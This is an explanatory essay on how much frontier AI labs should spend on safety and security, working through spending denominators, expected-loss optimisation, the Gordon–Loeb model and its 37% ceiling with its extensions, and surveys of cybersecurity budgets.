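# How much of frontier AI spending should go to safety and security

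## What is being divided, and how the share is measured

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Building and running these models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and the companies use a small part of that money to make the models less likely to cause harm and to protect them from theft and sabotage. How large that part should be is an economic question, and also a political one because researchers and lawmakers have proposed setting it at a fixed percentage.

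People who argue about the percentage often mean different things by it. A company can ask how much safety work pays for itself by preventing accidents and lawsuits. A government can ask how much is worth spending when losses to everyone else are included, which is usually more. An auditor has to use a figure that outsiders can check, which may be cruder than the company or the government wants.

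### What a frontier lab buys

Frontier AI spending mostly buys compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in chip-hours or dollars. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute (reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026). Staff cost less than chips. OpenAI's costs were higher, at $34 billion in 2025 against $13.07 billion of revenue, according to reported accounts that Cape Fear Advisors discuss in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

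The labs rent most of these chips. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use their parent companies' data centres.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) separates three main uses for a lab's chips. The first is inference, which means running a finished model for customers, for example to answer their questions or write their code. The second is capability research, which covers the research and training that make models more able. The third is safety research. A chip-hour used for one of these is unavailable for the other two. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so its managers can move capacity between uses, at least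 within limits. The company also warns that some of its leased infrastructure may turn out to be poorly suited to its needs.

R&D compute is the computing used for research and training, excluding what serves customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. By these estimates, dividing a safety budget by the cost of the final training runs gives a share about ten times as large as dividing it by the cost of all R&D compute.

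### What counts as safety and what counts as security

Safety spending is money, staff time or compute that a lab uses to make its models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research (work on getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and monitoring. For misuse alone, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 survey of current practice, lists five kinds of safeguard:

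- filtering dangerous material out of the training data
- post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves
- monitoring what users do with the model
- controlling who gets access
- evaluating the model before release

Security spending protects models, data and systems from theft, sabotage and intrusion. For example, Anthropic recorded in October 2026 that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices. It said it had also looked at what it would take to work air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks.

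Some work counts as both safety and security. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by the policy writer Ball (2025), would have each large developer publish a single "safety and security framework" that covers both dangerous-capability tests and the protection of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Combining the two makes sense because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the lab's monitoring and can try to train its refusals away, which can undo a lot of safety work. Software that watches AI agents inside a lab's own network also serves both purposes, since it may catch a misbehaving model or a human intruder. A lab can reasonably count that software as either safety or security spending, but should not count it twice.

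### One lab, six shares

A hypothetical lab spends $50 billion a year. It spends $40 billion of that on compute, with $25 billion for research and $15 billion for serving customers. Safety work uses $1.5 billion of the research compute. Of the remaining $10 billion in the budget, $5 billion pays for research staff, data and contractors. The lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 400 work on safety.

| Denominator | Size | Safety share |
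|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $25 billion | 6% |
| R&D budget (compute, staff, data, contractors) | $30 billion | 5% |
| All compute | $40 billion | 3.75% |
| Total spending | $50 billion | 3% |
| Headcount | 5,000 people | 8% |
| National income of a country the size of the United States | about $30 trillion | 0.005% |

Every row describes the same lab, but a critic can truthfully report its safety share as 3% and its press office as 8%, depending on how they measure it.

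R&D compute is the natural denominator for measuring how a lab divides its research effort. Anthropic estimated that safety took the same 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers compute allocation as one of three measures that the public could follow. Safety's share of all compute is less steady. If the invented lab doubled the compute that serves its customers, that share would fall from 3.75% to 2.7% with no change to the research programme.

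An R&D budget in dollars covers people as well as chips, and it can be defined in legal terms. Ball counts spending that accounting rules recognise and that is predominantly for frontier AI research and development, including staff, data and contracted services but not general overhead. The draft describes frontier research as activity "intended to develop or train" advanced models, so it isn't obvious whether a team that only tests finished models for danger counts.

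Headcount matters because safety research tends to need less compute than frontier training. Anthropic itself cautioned that a compute share therefore does not capture the whole effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. If each of the invented lab's 400 safety employees costs $1 million a year, its safety spending rises to $1.9 billion, or 3.8% of the total. National income is the right denominator only when asking how much a whole society should give up to reduce the risk.

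The numerator can vary just as much, depending on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs regularly publish how they divide their compute, and gives a made-up disclosure as an example. In it, 4% of all compute runs safeguard classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, and this is counted outside R&D. If the invented lab from earlier also ran classifiers on 4% of its compute, that would be $1.6 billion of the compute it uses to serve customers. Adding it to the $1.5 billion of safety research would bring safety to 7.75% of all compute.

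Real labs also differ in which compute counts as their own. Cloud partners sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the chips used for those sales, while OpenAI did not before 2026. Epoch AI estimates that how it treats this compute can change its figures for the two developers by around 10–25%. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to separate frontier AI from the rest of the parent company's business, and Epoch AI does not fully resolve this problem.

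The period measured also matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports $895.4 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's stock-market filing. That is nearly 48 times the $18.8 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Commitments cover future years, so dividing one year's safety budget by them gives a tiny share that means very little. Because compute grows quickly, a steady share can also hide a large increase in safety compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a lab that holds safety at 5% has twice as much safety compute half a year later.

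### When to stop spending

To judge whether it spends enough, a lab needs an estimate of expected loss, not just these percentages. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the loss if it happens, so a 5% chance of a $200 billion accident is an expected loss of $10 billion.

Economic models of safety spending differ a lot in their details, but in all of them the lab spends until the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss. If *s* is safety spending, *p(s)* is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *L* is the loss from the accident, then the lab wants to minimize *s* + *p(s)L*, so it spends until −*p′(s)L* = 1.

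Suppose the invented lab faces that 5% chance of a $200 billion accident over a year if it spends nothing on safety, and that every billion dollars halves the remaining risk. The first billion prevents $5 billion of expected loss, the second $2.5 billion, the third $1.25 billion, and the fourth only about $0.6 billion, which is less than it costs. The lab should stop at $2.8 billion, where an extra dollar of spending prevents just a dollar of expected loss. If it spent $4 billion, it would prevent $9.4 billion of expected loss in total, but the spending above $2.8 billion would cost more than the loss it prevented.

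The halving rate is invented, and for a real lab it is probably the hardest number to get. If a billion dollars removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, the lab should stop at about $0.5 billion, because more spending would remove too little risk to be worth it. If a billion removes nine tenths, the lab should stop at $1.4 billion, because little risk is left by then. So better safety techniques can justify a bigger or smaller budget, depending on how effective the lab's current techniques are.

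The best amount to spend also depends on whether externalities are counted, meaning the costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one deciding. If $160 billion of the $200 billion loss would fall on outsiders whom the lab never has to compensate, the lab's own expected loss is $2 billion. At the same halving rate as before, the lab would serve its own interests best by spending about $0.5 billion, while the best amount for society would still be $2.8 billion.

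Tail risk is the risk of a very large loss whose probability is small or poorly known. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected loss of $10 billion, the same as the accident above. If the chance is really one in a hundred, the expected loss is $100 billion and the stopping point moves to $6.1 billion. Nobody can tell which probability is right, because there is no series of past AI catastrophes to estimate it from. The right amount for this one lab ranges from about 1% to 12% of total spending, depending on the risk, who bears the loss and how well the work performs, so a single percentage is unlikely to be right for all labs in all years.

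A dollar of compute can cost a lab more than a dollar. When customers want more capacity than the lab has, moving chips to safety costs it sales as well as rent, and the safety work has to prevent enough loss to cover both. Anthropic describes such a shortage as its usual position in the filing that Gan cites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on inference, or $1.50 of revenue for each dollar spent on chips that served customers. That is an average, and the last chip may well have earned less.

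### Work that serves both safety and sales

Measuring the safety share requires telling safety work apart from other work, which often can't be done. Epoch AI gives post-training as an example of a stage with several purposes, because it can improve a model's reasoning and also stop the model from helping with malicious requests. Training a model to follow instructions is even harder to classify, because it makes the model less likely to do something harmful on its own and also makes it a much better product.

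Suppose the invented lab spends a further $2 billion of its R&D compute on instruction-following. Its safety share is 6% if it counts none of that spending as safety, 10% if it counts half, and 14% if it counts all of it. Work already counted as safety is also hard to classify, since legitimate safety research can make models more capable, as Gan points out.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure, and would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. This strictness suits their purpose, which is to slow AI progress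 by limiting the compute behind it, but it works less well as a measure of how much a lab cares about safety. A lab that builds safety into its main training runs would report a lower safety share than a rival that does the same work in a separate team.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a way to audit a lab's safety compute without judging what the work is for. Auditors would check that the lab publishes all code and outputs from that compute, with limited exceptions. The lab could still use it for capability research, but competitors could read the results.

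A lab that only wants to spend well can mostly ignore the labels. If a dollar of instruction-following work brings in 60 cents of extra profit and prevents 60 cents of expected loss, it is worth spending under either label. The labels matter when outsiders compare labs or set a minimum share for safety. If a rule required 10% of R&D compute to go to safety, the invented lab could comply by relabelling $1 billion of its instruction-following work as safety, without reallocating any compute.

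## How much a firm should spend to protect itself

A lab that wants to spend until the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss has to know how quickly its risk falls as it spends more. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out the best budget under different assumptions about how quickly risk falls. They were writing about information such as customer lists and strategic plans, but noted that their reasoning could also apply to other assets. Their model counts only losses to the firm itself.

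### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model has four quantities:

- *v*, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security.
- *L* is the loss from a breach, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks.
- *z* is the firm's additional security spending.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent *z*.

The firm can't change the probability of an attack, so the model includes it in *L*. If a breach would cost $20 billion and there is a 50% chance that someone attempts one, *L* is $10 billion. A firm that spends nothing more on security has an expected loss of *vL*.

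Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about *S*. An asset that nobody can break into stays that way whatever the firm spends. With no extra spending, the breach probability is *v*. Each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it, and with enough spending the firm can get the probability as close to zero as it likes without reaching it.

They also assume that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it minds a certain loss of $1 million as much as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. This is unrealistic for a loss that could destroy the firm, so they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A risk-averse firm would spend more.

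The net benefit of spending *z* is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost:

*[v − S(z, v)]L − z*

This is largest where *−S′(z, v)L = 1*, which is the same stopping rule as for safety spending. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss, the firm should spend nothing. It should never spend as much as *vL*, since it can't prevent more than the whole expected loss. A tighter limit requires a formula for *S*, and Gordon and Loeb tried two:

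- a power function, *S = v/(αz + 1)^β*, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- an exponential function, *S = v^(αz + 1)*, with α > 0

α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In the power function with β = 1, spending 1/α cuts the breach probability to half its original level, 2/α to a third and 3/α to a quarter. In the exponential function, every 1/α of spending multiplies the probability by *v*. If *v* is 10%, the first 1/α lowers the probability to 1% and the next to 0.1%. The lab whose accident risk halved with every billion dollars also followed an exponential curve, and its best budget of $2.8 billion was 28% of its $10 billion expected loss.

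### Where the 37% comes from

For the power function, the condition for the best budget is

*αβvL/(αz + 1)^(β+1) = 1*

Write *u* for *αz + 1*, the factor by which spending has improved protection when β = 1. Then *z = (u − 1)/α* and *vL = u^(β+1)/(αβ)*, so the ratio of best spending to expected loss is

*z/(vL) = β(u − 1)/u^(β+1)*

The ratio is zero when *u* is 1 and shrinks towards zero when *u* is very large. It peaks at *u = (β + 1)/β*, where it equals *(β/(β + 1))^(β+1)*. This peak is 25% for β = 1, about 30% for β = 2 and 35% for β = 10. As β grows, the peak approaches 1/*e*, about 37%, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms.

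The exponential function has the same limit. Its ratio is *ln(x)/x*, where *x = −αvL ln v*, and it peaks at 1/*e* when *x = e*.

Suppose attackers are certain to target a lab and have a 10% chance of success. A breach would cost the lab $10 billion, so the expected loss is $1 billion. With β = 1 and α = 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million of spending halves the breach probability. Then *αvL* is 10, *u* is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, and the lab should spend $216 million, which is 22% of the expected loss. The breach probability falls to 3.2%. Spending and the remaining expected loss total $532 million, compared with $1 billion with no spending.

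As with safety spending, the answer depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes:

| Spending that first halves the breach probability | Best spending | Share of the $1 billion expected loss | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | 9% | $100 million |
| $100 million | $216 million | 22% | $316 million |
| $250 million | $250 million | 25% | $500 million |
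| $500 million | $207 million | 21% | $707 million |
| $1 billion | nothing | 0% | $1 billion |

A ratio can be low because protection is cheap or because it is too expensive to be worth buying, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of how safe a lab is.

The 9% row matches a calibration in *SECAdvisor* (Franco, Omlin and colleagues, 2023), which presents a security-planning tool built around the model. In that calibration, spending a thousandth of the value at risk halves the breach probability. The figure is based on what two executives of a hypothetical company might estimate, so it is illustrative rather than measured.

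### Why the most exposed assets may get nothing

Under the power function, the best budget keeps rising with vulnerability once protection is worth buying. Under the exponential function, it rises and then falls, sometimes abruptly.

With the same $10 billion loss and α = 1 per $100 million, but the exponential function, how much the lab should spend depends on the attackers' initial chance of success. If that chance is 97%, the first $100 million lowers it to about 94% and prevents $291 million of expected loss, and the lab should spend about $3.6 billion in total. If it is 99%, the first $100 million lowers it to 98% and prevents only $99 million of expected loss, which is less than the amount spent. Later dollars prevent even less, so the lab should spend nothing, despite an expected loss of $9.9 billion.

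Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company quietly trying to sell a business unit. So many employees and contacts know about the sale that keeping it even mildly secret may cost more than it is worth. Published model weights are a more extreme case, since no amount of spending will make them secret again.

This is why they advise managers to look first at assets of middling vulnerability. But the advice depends on the exponential function, and the power function supports the opposite. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes a later extension by Matsuura that also weakens the advice. In that version, spending lowers both the chance of an attack and the chance that it succeeds, so very exposed assets deserve heavy spending if the deterrent effect is strong enough. In every version, the right amount to spend depends on how far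 the next dollar lowers the expected loss, which high vulnerability alone doesn't determine.

### What the 37% is a share of

The model has had a wide audience. In an interview with Smith Brain Trust (2022), Gordon recalled that the US Better Business Bureau had recommended it to small businesses. Readers can easily misread it as a rule that a firm should spend 37% of some budget on security, which is wrong in several ways.

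The 37% ceiling is a share of expected loss, and has no fixed relation to revenue, total costs or R&D compute. If the lab in the example has a total budget of $50 billion, its optimal spending of $216 million is 0.4% of that budget. If its expected loss and the cost of protection were both 20 times as high, it should still spend 22% of its expected loss, but that would be $4.3 billion, or nearly 9% of the same budget.

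Expected loss is also much smaller than potential loss. Gordon and Loeb say the difference is usually about a factor of ten, and that security vendors prefer to cite the potential loss. The $216 million is only 2% of the $10 billion that a breach would cost.

The ceiling applies only to new spending, because the vulnerability *v* already reflects the firm's existing guards, firewalls and staff. If a lab spends $500 million a year on security and still faces an expected loss of $1 billion, the $500 million does not count toward the ceiling, and the lab should add at most $368 million. The ceiling is also hard to test against surveys of security budgets, because they usually report total spending.

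A lab can do better by spending well below the ceiling. In the first row of the table, where protection is cheap, a lab that spent the full $368 million would bear about $394 million in spending and remaining expected loss, compared with $190 million if it spent $90 million.

### When the ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb proved the ceiling for their two functions but left open whether it holds for every function that meets their assumptions. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) showed that it does not, with an example in which a firm may need to spend up to 50% of its expected loss.

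A simple function that reaches 50% is *S = v(1 − z/b)²*, where *b* is the cost of complete protection. If the expected loss is $1 billion and *b* is also $1 billion, the best budget is $500 million. A straight line goes further. Suppose complete protection costs $990 million and every dollar up to that point removes the same amount of risk. Each dollar then prevents slightly more than a dollar of expected loss, so the firm should spend the whole $990 million. (A straight line breaks the assumption that each dollar does less than the one before, but only just.)

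The ceiling does hold if *S* is log-convex, as Baryshnikov and Lelarge showed independently, according to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. Log-convexity means that the proportion of the remaining risk that each dollar removes never rises as spending goes up. The reason it is enough takes only a few steps:

1. Let *k* be the proportion of the remaining risk that the last worthwhile dollar removes. Since that dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected loss, *kSL = 1*.
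2. Every earlier dollar removed at least the proportion *k*, so *S* is at most *v·e^(−kz)*.
3. Together these mean that *z/(vL)* is at most *kz·e^(−kz)*, which is never more than 1/*e*.

Franco and colleagues treat this result as an answer to Willemson's counterexample, but it only restricts the rule to certain kinds of breach function. Gordon and Loeb themselves accept the restriction. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), written with a colleague, they acknowledge that the 37% rule can fail, citing Willemson and also *Returns to information security investment* (Hausken, 2006), which tried breach functions of other shapes.

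Whether real security is log-convex is an empirical question, and there is reason to doubt it for AI labs because an intruder needs only one way in. If a lab closes nine of ten equally easy routes to its model weights, a determined thief will probably use the tenth, and closing that one removes nearly all the remaining risk. Protection of this kind reduces risk little until it is almost complete, so the lab may have to choose between a budget far above 37% of its expected loss and no extra spending.

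Fixed costs can also push the best budget above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security and can add to it a dollar at a time, but a lab that moves its research onto an isolated network has to pay a fixed cost first. In the $216 million example, spending brings the lab a net benefit of $468 million, so it would be worth paying a fixed cost of up to that amount. Its total spending could then reach $684 million, or 68% of the expected loss. If the fixed cost were higher, the best budget would be zero.

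Official security ratings create similar steps. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry plans to rate companies' security from three to five stars, and Kanai and Matsuura extend the Gordon–Loeb model to fit the plan. Each star level has a minimum cost and brings access to more customers. In Kanai and Matsuura's simulations, generous support for companies seeking three stars, the basic level, can keep them there by weakening their incentive to go on to four.

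In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found that the original model also lacks a condition on how the vulnerability that remains after spending depends on the initial vulnerability. Ebel and Mitra add such a condition, so that if two systems receive equal spending, the one that was more vulnerable at the start stays more vulnerable.

### Attacks that come in clusters

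The original model has a single period, so a firm can't use it to decide when to spend. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets attacks arrive over time, each making another more likely for a while. Attacks often cluster this way, for example when many intruders rush to use a newly discovered flaw. In the paper's illustrative simulation, a base rate of 27 attacks per period becomes a long-run average of 67.5 because attacks set off further attacks.

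In this version, the breach probability depends on the stock of protection the firm has built up, minus what has become obsolete as technology changes. If the lab's $216 million of protection lost 20% of its value a year, the lab would have to spend about $43 million a year to maintain it.

The firm also watches for attacks and spends faster after one arrives. Callegaro and colleagues find that this policy does significantly better than a fixed plan, and better than one that treats attacks as independent of each other. A lab following such a policy would see its security budget fluctuate from month to month, so the share it spends on security in a quiet period could look too low without being a mistake.

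### Attackers who respond

Most of these versions treat the chance of an attack as fixed, whatever the firm spends. In Matsuura's version and the star-rating model, spending can lower that chance, but the assumed formula leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. Real thieves can look at how well a target protects itself before deciding whether to attack and how much effort to put in.

Ebel and Mitra include this in their model, which borrows from a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender spends first. The attacker then chooses how many attempts to make, each of which costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*. The attacker gains *G* if any attempt succeeds, and makes no attempts if *s* is at or below *1 − e^(−c/G)*. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing *s* to that level the price of deterrence.

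Somewhat better defences can lead an attacker to make more attempts, because the few that would be enough against a weak system no longer are. Modest spending can therefore cost the defender more than it saves. The best choice is to spend enough to deter attacks, to spend some intermediate amount, or to spend nothing, and a small change in vulnerability can change which of these is best.

In one of the paper's examples, a breach costs the defender $100,000 and earns the attacker the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The attacker gives up when the chance of success per attempt falls to 9.5%. With an exponential breach function and α = 1 per $10,000, lowering the chance to that level costs about $24,000 if it starts at 50%. If it starts just under 80%, the cost is about $94,000, almost as much as the breach. The defender should still pay it, because an undeterred attacker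 would almost certainly get in. From the same starting point, the optimal spending under the original Gordon–Loeb model would be about $26,000. Above 80%, deterrence costs more than the breach, and the defender should spend nothing.

The attacker's costs and gains matter as much as the defender's losses. If attempts were a hundred times cheaper relative to the prize, deterring attacks from a starting vulnerability of 50% would cost about $90,000 instead of $24,000, even though the defender would have no more to lose. This is a problem for a lab that budgets from its own losses alone. A government that wants the lab's model weights may value them at far more than the lab would lose, and may find each attempt cheap. It may also keep trying when the expected payoff is negative, and the calculation doesn't include such attackers.

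### Spending per unit of AI deployed

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a firm that uses AI in its business. The firm chooses how much AI to deploy, *q*, and how much to spend on defending it, *d*. The probability of a breach through the new AI systems is *q/(q + d)*, and the damage from a breach is *λθq*.

Here λ measures the size of the loss from a breach, which depends on how well the firm contains an intruder and on its legal liability. θ is the AI's capability. Choi assumes that damage rises with θ because firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act before improving their controls to match. If a firm gives each system only the access it needs, the damage no longer depends on θ.

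For a given amount of AI, the firm minimises defence spending plus expected loss, *d + λθq²/(q + d)*. The solution is

*d/q = √(λθ) − 1*

If *λθ* is 1.21, its square root is 1.1 and the firm should buy 0.1 units of defence for each unit of AI, or 10%. If *λθ* is 1 or less, the firm should buy none, because the first unit of defence prevents no more loss than it costs.

| *λθ* | Defence per unit of AI | Breach probability that remains | Defence as a share of expected loss without it |
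|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.21 | 10% | 91% | 8% |
| 2 | 41% | 71% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The last column never exceeds 25% because Choi's breach probability is the Gordon–Loeb power function with β = 1, written in different notation. This probability covers only the added exposure from AI, so 100% means the firm has left that exposure undefended, not that a breach of the whole firm is certain.

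Choi defines *q* and *d* as normalised intensities, not dollars, so the second row doesn't imply that a firm should spend 10% of its AI budget on security. The scale of λ is also a convention. Choi sets λ to 1 for the global average cost of a data breach, $4.88 million in 2024, and with θ = 2 the formula then gives 19% for retail firms and 100% for healthcare firms. If he had set the average to 0.5, the same formula would give zero for retail and 41% for healthcare. The model can show which firms should spend relatively more, but it can't support any particular percentage.

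A firm can also protect itself by deploying less AI. With λ = 2, Choi's value for healthcare, the best amount of deployment falls from 1.5 to 1.0 as θ rises from 0.5 to 2. It then rises to 1.68 when θ reaches 5, because the productivity gains start to outweigh the extra risk. At θ = 2, healthcare and industrial firms both buy 1.0 units of defence. Healthcare's ratio of defence to deployment is twice as high only because it deploys half as much AI. A high security share can therefore come from cautious deployment as well as from a large security budget.

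### When to accept some attacks and when to stop them all

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who runs an AI system and an attacker who searches it for weaknesses. In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds. The defender can pay to find weaknesses sooner, through automated and human testing, and to repair the system faster after a break-in. Faster repair also discourages attacks, because a successful intruder has less time to profit.

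The attacker gives up when the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold rises with the value of access and with the attacker's skill at searching, and falls as searching becomes more expensive. (They call it θ, but it has nothing to do with Choi's θ.)

Whether the defender should aim for that threshold depends on how much protection costs. In the numerical example, both rates start at 1, the threshold is 4, and the expected loss without extra spending is also 4.

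- If a unit of discovery costs at least 2 and a unit of repair at least 6, the defender should spend nothing extra.
- If a unit of discovery costs at most 1, or a unit of repair at most 0.25, the defender should buy full deterrence.
- At other prices, the defender should buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue.

When discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the best budget is 1.4, or 35% of the expected loss, and the attacker still succeeds a third of the time. If the cost of discovery falls to 1, full deterrence is worth buying for 2.66, or 66% of the expected loss. So a lab whose testing methods improve might be right to spend much more on security, even well above the 37% ceiling.

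Full deterrence is harder to justify when the attacker has more to gain. If the repair rate is fixed, the most the defender should pay per unit of discovery is proportional to its own loss and the attacker's costs, and inversely proportional to the attacker's gain and skill. Considering only its own losses, a lab could therefore have good reason to settle for partial protection against its most motivated attackers.

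Majumdar and Chavan also ask how long it takes to find and fix every possible attack. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one, and repairs always work and last. By their bound, the defender can be 99% sure of having fixed them all after 1,382 rounds. Doubling the number of attacks adds only about 70 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery doubles the total. If new attacks keep becoming possible, for example because the system accepts longer inputs, the defender may eventually fix each one but always have others left to fix, so the firm has to keep paying for testing.

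In the investment model, the defender's loss depends on how long a break-in lasts, and repair ends the break-in. This fits attacks that trick an AI model into misusing its tools, because a lab can block them once it notices. It fits theft much less well, because repairs can't undo the loss of a copy of the model weights. The lab has to rely on prevention against theft, and in the investment model the discovery rate it needs for deterrence rises in proportion to the time repair takes.

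## What organisations spend on cybersecurity, and what that says about AI labs

To use any of these models, a firm has to estimate its expected loss and how much risk each extra dollar removes. Finding out what similar firms spend is much easier, because several organisations survey security chiefs and publish the average budget, usually as a share of revenue or of information technology (IT) spending.

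### What the surveys found

The advisory firm IANS runs one such survey with Artico Search, which recruits security executives. IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) draws on answers from 587 security chiefs, 88% of them in the United States. IANS states that no third party paid for the research, but both firms earn their income from security chiefs, who generally want bigger budgets.

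For *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed 1,080 professionals in sectors that EU law treats as highly critical. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample.

Some industries have their own figures. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed financial institutions with FS-ISAC, the industry's group for sharing information about cyber threats. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports the results of a 2026 benchmark by RH-ISAC, the equivalent group for retail and hospitality companies.

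| Respondents and year of spending | Share of IT budget | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly US organisations, 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% |
| EU organisations in critical sectors, 2024 | 9% | – |
| Financial institutions, 2019 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Retail and hospitality companies, 2025 | 5.8% | 0.75% |

By 2020, the financial institutions surveyed were spending 10.9% of their IT budgets on security, or about $2,700 per full-time employee, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Deloitte and FS-ISAC survey reveals why firms may need to prioritize*.

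Other benchmarks are lower. Avasant's *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025) puts security at around 7% of the IT budget, up from about 2% a decade earlier, but excludes capital spending. For *Consult the Board* (2024), the research firm Gartner surveyed 23 members of one of its client boards, which is too small a sample to base a budget on. Sixteen included security in their IT budget, and seven of those spent between 4% and 5.9% of that budget on security.

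Market totals give an even lower share. BizTechReports' *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide IT Spending to Grow* (2026) puts world IT spending at $6.31 trillion in 2026, and Software Strategies Blog cites a Gartner figure of $247.5 billion for the world security market. If both figures are for the same year, security is about 4% of the total. But the market figure covers what organisations buy from vendors and leaves out the pay of their own security staff, which is more than a third of the average budget in the IANS survey.

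The retail figures are inconsistent. Those companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT, so security at 0.75% of revenue should be about 19% of the IT budget, not the reported 5.8%. Perhaps different companies answered each question, or some counted security spending outside the IT budget.

Security spending is hard to find in a company's accounts. An older Gartner release, carried by FF News, noted that some of it is counted under networking equipment, desktop support and training that the personnel department pays for. Many of the people who do security work also have other duties. AI has added to the problem. In the 2026 IANS survey, 38% of organisations paid for AI security out of IT, data or innovation budgets (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*).

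The share of revenue spent on cybersecurity also tends to fall as companies get larger. In that edition, budgets ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*). At those two thresholds, the budgets are 1% and 0.3% of revenue. An average across all sizes therefore overstates the share that a very large company typically spends.

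### How firms arrive at their budgets

A firm that followed the Gordon–Loeb model would change its budget when breaches became more likely or more costly, or when protection became cheaper. There is some sign of this in the 2026 IANS survey, where 48% of security chiefs whose budgets grew gave increased business or operational risk as a reason. But only 3% of them cited a major breach in their industry, and 78% of those with shrinking budgets cited company-wide cost-cutting, which doesn't make attacks less likely.

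Ownership and financial performance mattered most for growth in security budgets, according to an IANS report quoted in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026). Budgets grew by an average of 14% at venture-backed companies and 1% at government bodies. Part of that gap may be sensible, since start-ups tend to grow quickly and have more to protect each year. Deloitte similarly found that spending cuts in banking and insurance reduced security's share of revenue.

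The law is the main influence on security spending in Europe. In an ENISA survey, 70% of respondents named regulatory compliance as a driver of their security investment. They could pick up to three answers, so they may also have weighed risk, but a firm that spends to satisfy a regulator is likely to stop once it complies.

Firms also copy each other's security budgets, and IANS encourages it. In its 2025 report, IANS advises security chiefs to research their peers' budget trends before asking for money, and suggests using the benchmark to warn about falling behind. Copying is a reasonable shortcut if the peers face similar risks and some of them have worked out what they need. If they are all copying too, the average mostly reflects what they spent before.

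Security's share of IT spending can also change for reasons unrelated to security. In the IANS data, it rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025, even though security budgets grew by 4% that year. For a single firm with the same growth in its security budget to see the same fall, its IT spending would have to grow by about 14%. IANS attributes the fall to a rebound in IT spending, driven by AI and cloud infrastructure. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on 355 security chiefs at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, describes the same pattern. A company that buys a lot of AI chips will see its security share fall even if it protects everything as well as before.

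### Whether higher spending means fewer breaches

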